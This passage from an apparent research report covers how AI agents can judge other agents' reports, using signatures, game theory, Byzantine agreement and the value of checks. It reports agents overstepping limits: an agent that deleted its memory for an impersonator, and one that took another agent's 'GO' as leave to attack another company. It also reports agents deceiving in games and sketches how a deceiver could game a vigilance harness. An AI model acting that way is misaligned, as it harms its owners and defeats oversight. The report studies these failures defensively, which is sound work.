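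Anderson says models that monitor other models should ideally come from a different family. He notes that companies usually use a different model for this, but less often one from a different family. Any model, whatever its family, may report a pass if the log it reads leaves out the failed tests. The coordinating agent would learn more by having an agent from another family rerun the tests without seeing the first report.

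### Who sent the message

A record of where a report came from is useful only if it names the right source. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher changed their chat display name to match that of the owner of Ash, an AI agent. Ash recognized the impersonation in the channel where the two had already been talking, because the researcher's permanent user ID did not match the owner's. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory files, and let the researcher reassign control over it.

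Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. This works only where such IDs exist, and it doesn't help if someone has taken over the owner's account.

A digital signature gives stronger evidence of who sent a message. The sender signs the message with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The recipient still has to know whose key it is, and can't tell the owner's signature from one made by someone who stole the key.

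Agents in the July incident began signing messages after one of them accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues found at least 19 agents that had published keys, and 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that the same key holder had sent several messages, but nothing showed that the holder was entitled to the name. One agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it, and then announced that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorization.

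Proof of identity can't make a report more reliable than the agent that sent it. Suppose that 5% of messages in the coding agent's name come from impostors who always report a pass. An unsigned "pass" would then raise the coordinating agent's belief from 70% to just over 90%. A valid signature would rule out the impostors and raise the belief to 92%, the figure for a genuine report, but the coding agent could still have misread its test output.

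| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Who sent the message? | A permanent account ID, or a signature that matches a key known to be the sender's |
| Has anyone changed it? | A signature |
| Is the claim true? | The sender's evidence and track record, or a direct check |
| Can the sender give permission? | A record from the person or organisation in charge that covers this action |

An agent may know who sent a message and still be wrong about what the sender can authorize. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognized that this would be unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission, reasoning "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", and continued. A signature would have confirmed who sent the "GO" but would not have made it valid, because none of the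 agents had the right to permit an attack on another company. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

Shapira and colleagues found the same weakness in less dramatic requests. Their agents carried out most of the tasks that people other than their owners asked for. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. But an agent resisted false claims of authority when another researcher sent it messages formatted to look like official system commands. It refused more than 14 variations and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

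Suppose the coding agent tells the coordinating agent that the user has approved deleting the old database. A signature would show that the coding agent sent the message, and a good track record would make it more likely that the user did approve something. Because nobody can undo the deletion, the coordinating agent should look for the approval in the user's own messages, or in a permission system that the coding agent can't change. It should also check that the approval names this database and still applies, since the user may have agreed last week to delete a test copy, not the customer records.

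## Handling reporters who intend to deceive

When the row counts of the two databases matched, the coordinating agent's belief in the report rose from 85% to 99.3%, because only 4% of false reports would have had matching counts. That 4% is plausible when false reports come from mistakes or careless overclaiming, but an adversarial reporter, one that chooses its messages to make the recipient act against the recipient's own aims, can prepare for the check. If the coding agent wanted to destroy the customer records, it could fill the new tables with the right number of worthless rows and wait for the coordinating agent to delete the originals.

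Even a small chance of sabotage can rule out the deletion. Suppose 1 coding agent in 100 is a saboteur whose reports are false but always have matching counts. Out of 10,000 reports, 100 come from saboteurs. The other 9,900 include 8,415 true reports, 8,247 of them with matching counts, and 1,485 false reports, 59 of them with matching counts. So 8,247 of the 8,406 reports with matching counts are true, or 98.1%, which is below the 99% that the deletion requires.

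Eilat and Neeman (2023) point out that a reporter can deceive without lying, and that a lie need not deceive anyone. According to *Lying and deception in games*, nobody can deceive a recipient who ignores every message. But that recipient also learns nothing from honest reporters, so game theorists have studied how much a recipient can learn from a reporter with its own motives.

### Messages between agents with different aims

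Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something the recipient doesn't, and a recipient whose decision affects them both. In an equilibrium of this model, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. When the two want different things, the sender's message in equilibrium gives only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose the coding agent knows how long the migration will take, and every length from 0 to 100 hours is equally likely. The coordinating agent wants to budget the right number of hours, but the coding agent wants 10 more than the migration needs. If the coordinating agent believed exact figures, the coding agent would add 10 hours to each one. The coordinating agent would learn to subtract 10, the coding agent would add more, and eventually the coordinating agent could no longer work out the migration's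 length from the figures.

The coding agent can still report honestly if its messages are less precise. Suppose it reports only "short" for jobs under 30 hours and "long" for the rest, and the coordinating agent budgets the middle of each range, 15 hours for "short" and 65 for "long". For a job of exactly 30 hours, the coding agent wants a budget of 40, which is 25 hours away from either budget, so it gains nothing by switching messages. It prefers the 15-hour budget for shorter jobs and the 65-hour budget for longer ones, so it has no reason to lie.

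The standard version of the model assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal budget. The number of ranges that the coding agent can credibly report is then the largest whole number n for which

2 × n × (n − 1) × extra hours wanted < 100

| Extra hours the coding agent wants | What it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact figure |
| 2 | One of five ranges |
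| 10 | One of two ranges |
| 25 or more | Nothing |

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* cover the two extremes. If both sides want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, both do only as well as they would with meaningless messages.

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that people's messages became less informative as their preferences moved apart. However, Dilme (2018) showed that communication can be imprecise even when aims differ only slightly.

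The coordinating agent should give little weight to precise details that suit the reporter. If a coding agent that wants extra time asks for 43 hours, the coordinating agent may be able to conclude only that the job is long. A designer can also make reports more informative by bringing the two agents' aims closer, for example by not penalising the coding agent when it admits that a job is only partly done.

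### Honesty until the stakes are high

A deceiver may tell the truth for a long time. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a recipient who is unsure of an adviser's motives and can judge them only by what the adviser does. An adviser becomes credible by being accurate and useful, so even an enemy can gain by behaving like a friend. The theory also describes when an adviser benefits from exploiting that reputation to deceive the recipient.

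Suppose the coding agent gains one point from each job it receives and expects 20 more jobs if it keeps the coordinating agent's trust. Lying about an ordinary job would gain it 3 points but lose it the 20 points from future jobs, so it stays honest. Lying about the deletion would gain it 100 points, so it lies. If it expected the company to replace it after the current job, it would have no future points to lose and might lie for 3 points.

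The coordinating agent can't tell from the coding agent's track record whether it is waiting until the deletion to lie, because an honest agent and a patient deceiver would have the same record up to that point. If the coordinating agent began with a 1% suspicion of this, its suspicion should still be 1% after fifty accurate reports.

A common response is to start with small stakes. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that when two parties' aims may conflict strongly, the best arrangement starts with minor decisions and moves on to more important ones. In their model the recipient has the hidden motive, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a recipient who doubts a reporter. But the paper also describes earlier models and a laboratory experiment in which starting small helped people cooperate when they might betray each other.

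Giving an agent small jobs first can expose an impatient deceiver, but a patient one will pass them all. If the stakes then rise steadily, it can predict when a lie will gain it the most.

### Traitors within a group

An adversarial reporter can also send different messages to different recipients. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around an enemy city who must act together although some are traitors. A commander sends the others an order. All the loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent.

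In a group of three agents, one dishonest agent can prevent the other two from agreeing. Suppose the coordinating agent tells a website agent and a billing agent which database to use. The website agent receives "new", but the billing agent claims to have received "old". Either the coordinating agent sent two different orders or the billing agent is lying, and the website agent sees the same messages in both cases. It has to obey "new", in case the coordinating agent is honest. By the same reasoning, an honest billing agent that received "old" has to obey "old". A dishonest coordinating agent can therefore make them use different databases.

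Adding a fourth agent solves the problem if there is only one traitor. The three recipients tell one another what they received, and each follows the majority. If the coordinating agent is honest and one recipient lies, each honest recipient has two votes for the real order. If the coordinating agent is the traitor, the three honest recipients all see the same three votes, so they make the same decision.

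Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m traitors, so fewer than a third can be traitors. Two traitors, for example, require a group of at least seven. Approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, is just as hard to reach as exact agreement.

Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. A recipient can't alter a signed order when passing it on, and a commander who signs two conflicting orders reveals that it is deceptive.

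These methods produce agreement, but the agents can agree on something false. If the coding agent sends the same false report to ten agents, the procedure will lead all ten to accept it. The procedure stops a traitor from dividing the group, but the group still needs evidence about whether the report is true.

The unsigned procedure also assumes that each recipient knows who sent a message, which fails if an attacker can invent identities. The procedure tolerates four traitors in a group of 13, so nine honest agents can withstand an attacker that controls four names, but not one that controls five. If the agents instead vote on whether a report is true, ten fake agents can outvote nine honest ones.

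Signatures don't prevent fake identities, because an attacker can create a different key for every name. The operator has to control who can join the system, for instance by issuing one key to each agent it starts. If outsiders can join, recipients could count one vote per verified owner, however many agents that owner runs.

A reporter can also escape a bad record by taking a new name. Under the beta model, an agent with one correct report and three false ones has an estimated reliability of 33%, but it would start again at 50% under a new name. Recipients should set their initial estimate for unknown reporters low enough that an agent gains nothing by abandoning a bad record.

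### Misleading with true statements

If the coordinating agent demands proof of every claim, a deceiver can choose which proof to supply. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of cheap talk, such as Crawford and Sobel's, in which lying doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff, with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Requiring a tamper-proof log with every report makes reporting more like verifiable disclosure, but the agent can still leave out the logs that look bad.

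Suppose a sound migration always passes the tests, while a faulty one fails them at random 70% of the time. The coding agent runs the tests ten times and sends the log of one run that passed. The log is genuine, but a faulty migration would produce at least one pass in ten runs 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The log therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. If the coordinating agent had chosen a single run in advance, a pass would have had a ratio of 1 / 0.3, or 3.3.

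The coordinating agent can prevent this by asking for every log, or by deciding which run will count before anyone sees the results. If it knows that the coding agent could have sent all ten logs but sent only one, it should treat the nine missing logs as evidence of failure.

*Under the Influence* cites work by Fang and colleagues (2026) that suggests people are not vigilant about speakers who deceive them with selective truths, which are true statements chosen so that listeners will naturally draw a false conclusion.

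### How often model agents deceive in games

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models do what they announce. Five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose its real action. The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in single-model and mixed groups.

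In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. If all order the cheap dish, each earns 3 points. A diner who alone orders the expensive dish earns 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8. If all order the expensive dish, each earns 2. An agent can therefore gain by announcing "cheap" and ordering "expensive", as long as the others keep ordering the cheap dish.

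How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game, so a designer who measured its honesty in only one game would learn little about its honesty in the others. In groups made up of copies of the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in Weakest Link but 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% in a fishing game to 98.6% in a game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded.

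In the games with the highest rates of broken announcements, agents had planned more than 90% of them, writing in their private plans that they would announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. In the rest, it seems to have switched actions after hearing the other agents.

The experiment's design probably raised the share of planned deception. The instructions told agents to maximise their own outcome, and asked separately what they would do and what they would announce. Each agent also saw its private plan again before the final choice, which made the plan easier to follow. Shi and colleagues add that a written plan may not reflect what drives the model's choice, and they warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

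An agent can break an announcement without trying to take advantage of anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents playing together broke 98.4% of their announcements, but mostly by announcing "expensive" and ordering "cheap". They earned 2.99 points each. GPT-5.2 agents broke almost as many but earned only 2.00 each, because they all ordered the expensive dish.

Honest agents didn't always cooperate. When Claude and GPT agents played together, about 90% of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, they still ordered "expensive" but announced it truthfully. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, while their earnings stayed at 2 points. An agent can therefore believe another's announcements without expecting it to cooperate.

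Some agents became much more or less deceptive as they played, so a record from their early rounds would have been misleading. Claude agents playing together in the Diner's Dilemma broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10% to more than 30%.

Trusting agents did badly in mixed groups. One Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points in the Diner's Dilemma, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, compared with 2.62 for the others. Llama behaved as if announcements were commitments, while the other models treated them as non-binding. Letting Llama announce last, after it had heard everyone else, lowered its earnings further.

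The losses were much smaller in most of the other games, where following an agent's announcement doesn't transfer points to that agent. The games also involve promises about future actions, while the coding agent's report describes work it has already done.

### How agents respond to good and bad advice

*Under the Influence* tests agents on three kinds of task that are closer to ordinary work. In the first, an agent follows links between websites to find a safe download of a video game without installing a virus. In the second, it chooses the best of four online listings, one of which is a scam. In the third, it chooses which of four proposed code changes will repair a security fault, without being able to run the code. The first two kinds draw on real websites, listings and scams. The paper uses four web tasks, ten listing tasks and ten code tasks.

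Six models attempted the tasks alone and with an adviser, played by GPT-5. The adviser knew the right answer and was told to lead the agent either towards it or away from it. The agent knew only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the three kinds of task.

| Model | Alone | With malicious advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
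| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the average by 40.6 percentage points, and good advice raised it by 19.9. The fall was largest on the web tasks (50 points) and smallest on the code tasks (26 points). Claude Opus 4.8 went from 75% to zero on the web tasks but lost only 10 points on the code tasks. How well a model did alone did not reliably predict how well it resisted bad advice.

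With only 24 tasks, the figures for individual models are rough. Each kind of task has equal weight, so one web task counts as much as two and a half purchase tasks. The overall effect is still clear, because all six models did much worse with malicious advice.

The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised action on a scale from −1 (it would defeat the task's aim) to +1 (it would achieve the aim or make the best possible progress). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and good advice +0.54. The researchers conclude that the agents can evaluate advice but don't, because they trust the adviser too readily.

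This explanation is plausible and fits Pradhan and Goley's results with impossible statistics, but some of the ratings behind the average are weak. Claude Opus 4.8 gave malicious advice an average of only −0.17, and on the web tasks even good advice averaged +0.05 across the models, so an agent that acted on its ratings would still make mistakes.

### The vigilance harness

The researchers turned these ratings into a "vigilance harness", a program that controls what the model sees and combines its answers. At each decision, it does the following:

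1. It asks the model to turn the advice into one action, such as "merge change B".
2. It asks the model to rate that action from −1 to +1, without showing it the adviser's words. This rating is v.
3. It asks the model what it would do on its own, without showing it the advice or the rating.
4. It updates a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5.
5. It compares the new trust score with the agent's self-estimate, the share of such tasks that the agent can solve alone. If the two actions differ, it takes the advised one only when trust is higher.

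The persuasive wording therefore can't influence the model's rating or its own choice. The harness updates trust by treating a high rating as more likely from a helpful adviser and a low rating as more likely from a malicious one:

Bayesian estimate = trust × (1 + v) / [trust × (1 + v) + (1 − trust) × (1 − v)]

new trust = trust + 0.5 × |v| × (Bayesian estimate − trust)

The second formula moves trust only part of the way to the Bayesian estimate, and by less when the rating is close to zero.

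Suppose trust is 0.5 and the model rates the advised action at −0.5. The Bayesian estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.25. The new trust is 0.5 + 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4375. If the rating is +0.5, the Bayesian estimate is 0.75 and trust rises to 0.5625. An agent with a self-estimate of 0.7 ignores the advice either way.

On the first piece of advice, a positive rating v raises trust to 0.5 + v² / 4, so the rating has to be at least 0.9 for trust to exceed 0.7. With ratings of +0.5, trust passes 0.7 after four pieces of advice, but the purchase and code tasks allowed only one decision each.

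This explains most of the harness's results. It raised the average under malicious advice from 30.6% to 66.9%, because the agents mostly ignored the adviser and did nearly as well as they had alone. They also ignored much of the good advice, so their average with good advice fell from 91.1% to 73.9%.

The researchers compared the harness with a simple warning that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believed it was correct.

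| Method | Malicious advice | Good advice | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Advice without protection | 30.6% | 91.1% | 60.9% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Harness, measured self-estimate | 66.9% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| Harness, self-estimate set to 0.8 | 68.1% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Harness, self-estimate set to 0.5 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 64.4% |
| Harness, self-estimate set to 0.2 | 1.4% | 73.6% | 37.5% |

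The warning lowered scores under good advice almost as much as the harness did, but recovered only half as much under malicious advice. On the code tasks it recovered less than one point. However, it requires less generated text for each decision than the harness does. The warning also did better than the harness under malicious advice in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the researchers tested separately. The models had overrated harmful moves there, and the harness depends on those ratings.

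If good and malicious advisers were equally common, an agent that ignored all advice would have done slightly better than one with the harness, scoring 71.2% against 70.4%. On the code tasks, however, agents averaged 73% with the harness and 67% alone. The models rated good advice on those tasks at +0.92 on average, just high enough for a first piece of advice to outweigh a self-estimate of 0.7. The harness is therefore most useful when a model can recognise a good action it would not have found itself.

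Whether the harness helps also depends on the share of malicious advisers. On these averages, unprotected agents would do better than agents with the harness if more than about 68% of the advice were good. That comparison counts every failure equally, although a virus may do far more harm than a poor purchase.

A low self-estimate is dangerous in this design. Even an action rated −1 lowers trust only from 0.5 to 0.25, which is still above a self-estimate of 0.2, so an agent with that self-estimate follows the first piece of advice however bad it looks. At that setting, agents given malicious advice failed every purchase and code task. A designer could prevent this by making the agent refuse any action with a negative rating, whatever the trust score.

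The harness works better for proposals than for factual reports. If the coding agent proposes deleting the old database, a separate query can assess the deletion without including the coding agent's arguments. Such a query might have helped the agent that took another agent's "GO" as authorization in the July 2026 incident. But if the coding agent reports only that all tests pass, there is no action to rate, and the value of any later deletion depends on whether the report is true.

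### When the deceiver knows the rule

A deceiver that knows the recipient's rule can plan around it. Against the harness, it could build trust with good advice and then exploit that trust, as Sobel's theory predicts. Ten pieces of advice that the model rates at +0.5 would raise trust from 0.5 to 0.90. If the deceiver then recommended an action that the model rated at −0.5, trust would fall only to 0.86. An agent with a self-estimate of 0.7 would follow the advice even though its own rating of the action was negative.

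The published tests don't cover this attack, because each adviser was either helpful or malicious throughout a task. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use their tasks to train models to be more persuasive and escape detection by vigilant agents.

Keeping the rule secret is weak protection, since a reporter can learn much of it by watching which of its messages succeed. A more reliable defence is to limit what any single report can trigger. For example, the coordinating agent could lock the old database and keep it for 30 days instead of deleting it. Suppose this still saves an hour if the report is true, but acting on a false report now loses 5 hours instead of 100. The threshold for acting falls from 99% to 5 / 6, or 83%. The coordinating agent's starting figure of 85% would still be enough after allowing for a 1% chance of sabotage.

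The limit also reduces what a deceiver can gain. In the earlier example, the coding agent lied about the deletion because 100 points were worth more than 20 future jobs. If no report could gain it more than 5 points, it would do better to stay honest until only a few jobs remained. This deters only reporters that care about future jobs, but the limit also caps the damage other reporters can do.

An attacker can try to evade the limit by spreading the harm across many reports. The coding agent might ask for permission to delete one table at a time, or send requests under several names. The limit should therefore cover everything that depends on one source over a given period, including what other agents do because of its reports. Some actions can't be made small or reversible. Customer records sent to a stranger can't reliably be recovered, so the coordinating agent should require evidence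 or approval that the reporter doesn't control before sending any.

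## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

Evidence that the coding agent doesn't control, such as a fresh count of the rows in both databases, takes time to collect. The coordinating agent can decide how much time to spend on such a check by comparing its average result with and without it.

### The value of a perfect check

As before, p is the probability that the report is true, G the gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss if it is false. With a perfect check, the agent would act on every true report and no false ones. How much the check helps depends on what the agent would do without it.

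If the agent is confident enough to act without a check, the check saves it from false reports, which would cost (1 − p) × L on average. If it isn't confident enough, the check lets it act on true reports, which gains p × G on average. In both cases the check is worth the smaller amount:

value of a perfect check = the smaller of (1 − p) × L and p × G

Suppose running two databases has become more work, so deleting the old one would now save 10 hours instead of one. Deleting it after a false report would still lose 100 hours. If the coordinating agent is 95% sure the report is true, (1 − p) × L is 5 hours and p × G is 9.5, and a perfect check is worth the smaller of the two, 5 hours. At 99%, it is worth only 1 hour. At 80%, the agent wouldn't delete the database without a check, and a perfect check is worth 8 hours. The value peaks at about 9 hours when the agent is 91% sure, which is the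 threshold for deleting without a check.

Higher stakes don't always justify more checking. If L rose from 100 hours to 10,000, an agent that was 95% sure would no longer delete the database unchecked. But a perfect check would be worth only 9.5 hours, because its only benefit would be letting the agent collect the gain from deleting.

A check is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that new information doesn't change the average loss from an action the agent has already settled on. Some results would raise the agent's estimate of the risk and others would lower it, but on average the estimate stays where it started. A planner that values checks only by how much they reduce the risk of a fixed action would therefore never check anything.

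### Imperfect checks

Most checks sometimes pass a false report or fail a true one. If the agent acts only when the report passes:

average gain with the check = p × (share of true reports that pass) × G − (1 − p) × (share of false reports that pass) × L

The check is worth the agent's average gain with it minus the average gain without it. If the difference is negative, the agent should ignore the result, and the check is worth nothing.

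In the earlier example, the row counts matched for 98% of true reports and 4% of false ones. If the agent is 95% confident in the report, deleting the database only if the counts match gains an average of 0.95 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.04 × 100, or 9.1 hours. Deleting it without a check gains an average of 4.5 hours, so the check is worth 4.6 hours. The table compares this check with the text classifier that is right 74.4% of the time and with a human judge's impression.

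| Belief before the check | Perfect check | Row count | Text classifier | Human impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 hours | 7.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 0 |
| 95% | 5.0 hours | 4.6 hours | 1.3 hours | 0 |
| 99% | 1.0 hour | 0.8 hours | 0 | 0 |

The human impression is worth nothing in any row because it never moves belief across the 91% threshold. At 95%, for example, a verdict of "lie" lowers belief only to 94%, so the agent deletes the database anyway.

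An imperfect check can also be useless because the stakes are too low or too high. Suppose the coordinating agent is 85% sure of the report and deleting the database would still save 10 hours. If a mistaken deletion would lose less than about 1.2 hours, the agent should delete even when the row counts don't match. If it would lose more than about 1,400 hours, even matching counts wouldn't justify the deletion. Checking the counts can change the decision only when the potential loss is between those two figures. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which an agent can go from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check as the stakes rise.

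Doctors use the same reasoning when deciding whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews one study of patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. In that study, a common test could change a stable hospital patient's treatment only if the probability of tuberculosis before the test was between 8.2% and 97%.

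Two checks can be valuable together even if neither is worth anything alone. An agent that considers such checks one at a time would reject both. Suppose the agent has odds of 5.7 to 1 and needs 100 to 1. A check with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds only to 28 to 1, but a second, independent check of the same quality raises them to 142 to 1.

A check may also depend on the same faulty tool as the report. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a choice between a quick test program that may have broken and a slower independent reviewer. Suppose the coordinating agent is 95% sure of the report. Rerunning the tests takes half an hour and passes 10% of false reports, but passes everything if the test system is broken. A reviewer takes an hour and a half and passes 20% of false reports. If neither check ever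 fails a true report, rerunning the tests is better when the chance of a broken test system is below one third, and the reviewer is better when it is above.

In Anand and Singh's model, checking whether the test system is broken has no value if the same choice is best either way. Their results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show how the choice works but not how often real tools break.

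Wang and colleagues built a program that chooses checks by their value before an agent acts on something in its memory. In a simulated set of everyday software tools, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. In a second environment, a simpler version spent 21% less than the fixed policy, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks (28.0% compared with 30.5%).

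### Learning about the reporter

A check on one report also helps the recipient judge later ones. Suppose the coding agent is equally likely to be careful, with 95% of its reports true, or careless, with 60% true. Acting on a true report saves 2 hours and acting on a false one loses 6, so the coordinating agent should act if it is more than 75% sure the report is true. It is 77.5% sure, so it would act without a check. A perfect check would remove the 22.5% chance of losing 6 hours, saving 1.35 hours on average. If the check takes 1.5 hours, it isn't worthwhile for this report alone.

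If the check shows that the report is true, the coordinating agent's belief in the next one rises to 81%. If the report is false, that belief falls to 64%, and the coordinating agent stops acting on the coding agent's reports. Being able to stop raises the average gain from each later report from 0.2 hours to 0.4. This justifies the check if the coordinating agent expects at least one more report. With ten more, the check gains an extra 2 hours.

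This calculation assumes that the coordinating agent wouldn't otherwise learn whether the reports were true, perhaps because faults take months to appear. If faults appear quickly, the coordinating agent can learn the same thing from ordinary work without a check, provided it can tell who was responsible. For example, if two coding agents migrate separate sets of tables, it can tell from a missing table which one made the mistake, but it can't if they work on all the tables together.

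Some language models check less as they learn that a partner is reliable. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested six models in a game where four agents each knew one part of a password. An agent could pay a coin to check another part, and an agent that tried a wrong password died. Three of the agents were copies of the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script. When the scripted agent was always right, four of the models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than versions with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game with memory and 4.9 without it. Memory made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made 5.7 checks with it and 6.2 without.

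After the scripted agent made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused more of their checks on it, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team. Focusing on the agent that failed takes less effort if that agent caused the mistake, but checking everyone makes sense if the agents might share a faulty tool.

### Random and targeted checks

A coordinating agent that receives hundreds of reports has to choose which to check because it can't check them all. Suppose it can check 10 of 100 reports and will act on the rest unchecked. Each report has a 5% chance of being false. Acting on a false report would waste 100 hours for ten of the reports and 2 hours for the other 90. If the checks are perfect, checking the ten high-stakes reports would prevent an average loss of 50 hours. Checking ten reports at random would include one high-stakes report on average and prevent an average loss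 of about 6 hours.

Evidence from factory inspections also favours targeting. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the rate of inspections at some industrial plants, choosing the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more. In simulations based on the experiment, the inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted.

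Random checks still have two uses. First, they keep track records accurate. Without them, the coordinating agent might not notice if the share of false low-stakes reports rose from 5% to 50%. Second, even a few random checks can expose a recurring fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organization's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those 8. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and 69% over three.

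Checks are also useful against a reporter that plans around them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who must spread a few visits over many periods while the other side keeps count of them. If the other side could predict the next visit, it could cheat at another time. Inspection games therefore usually have a solution in which both sides choose at random, as *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes. The coordinating agent can check high-stakes reports more often while giving every report some chance of a check.

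Random checks can also deter lying if the reporter cares about the penalty. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, give a condition for this. If a lie and a true report take equal effort to write, lying doesn't pay when

chance of detection ≥ gain from a successful lie / (gain + penalty)

If a successful lie gains the reporter 1 point and a detected lie loses it 2, the recipient has to catch at least a third of lies to remove the average gain from lying.

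Bańka and Chudziak tested random checks with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. The trader attached up to four checkable claims to each proposal, and the risk manager audited 30% of proposals. When each audit checked one randomly chosen claim, 0.6% of approved deals broke the rules, compared with 1.0% when it checked every claim. They conclude that the threat of a spot check was enough to keep the trader honest.

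Their results don't support that conclusion well. Fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the rules even with no audits, so there was little dishonesty to deter. Auditing 30% of proposals was also too little to make lying unprofitable by their own condition, which required the risk manager to catch at least 33% of lies with the standard rewards and 67% in a version where lying was more tempting, so the trader probably behaved well for some other reason.

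### How well language models choose their checks

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, published in October 2026, tests whether language models rely on, check and help their partners as much as they should. Its 324 scenarios fall into 23 categories, including choosing between advisers, dividing work and reviewing plans. Each scenario involves three consecutive decisions. The model is given all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step, taking into account its effect on later ones.

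In one scenario, a model has to complete a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. For each job, it can use a partner for free or pay for a guaranteed backup. A software change after the first job may alter the partner's ability at X. If the partner succeeds at the first job, it has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last one. The risk of failure then gives the partner an expected cost of 3.18, slightly less than the backup's 3.50. If the partner fails the first job, its chance of succeeding at the last one is 51%, and the backup is cheaper. The result of the Y job should not affect the last choice, because the partner's abilities at X and Y are independent.

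The researchers tested seven models. The table shows how often each model made the best choice at all three steps, and what it chose first in three groups of scenarios.

| Model | All three choices best | Unnecessary tests, of 32 | Useful tests skipped, of 42 | Paid a little more to learn, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
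| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

DeepSeek and Qwen scored low partly because they sometimes gave answers the scoring program couldn't read. Each such answer ended the scenario and counted as an error.

The middle two columns come from 74 scenarios in which a model could pay to test one of two partners before work began. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of them. In the other 32, the models together bought 108 unnecessary tests, and 61 of these would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Of the 108 tests, 107 were of the partner that was certain to stay. The models seem to have taken into account that information about this partner would remain valid, but not whether they would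 use it.

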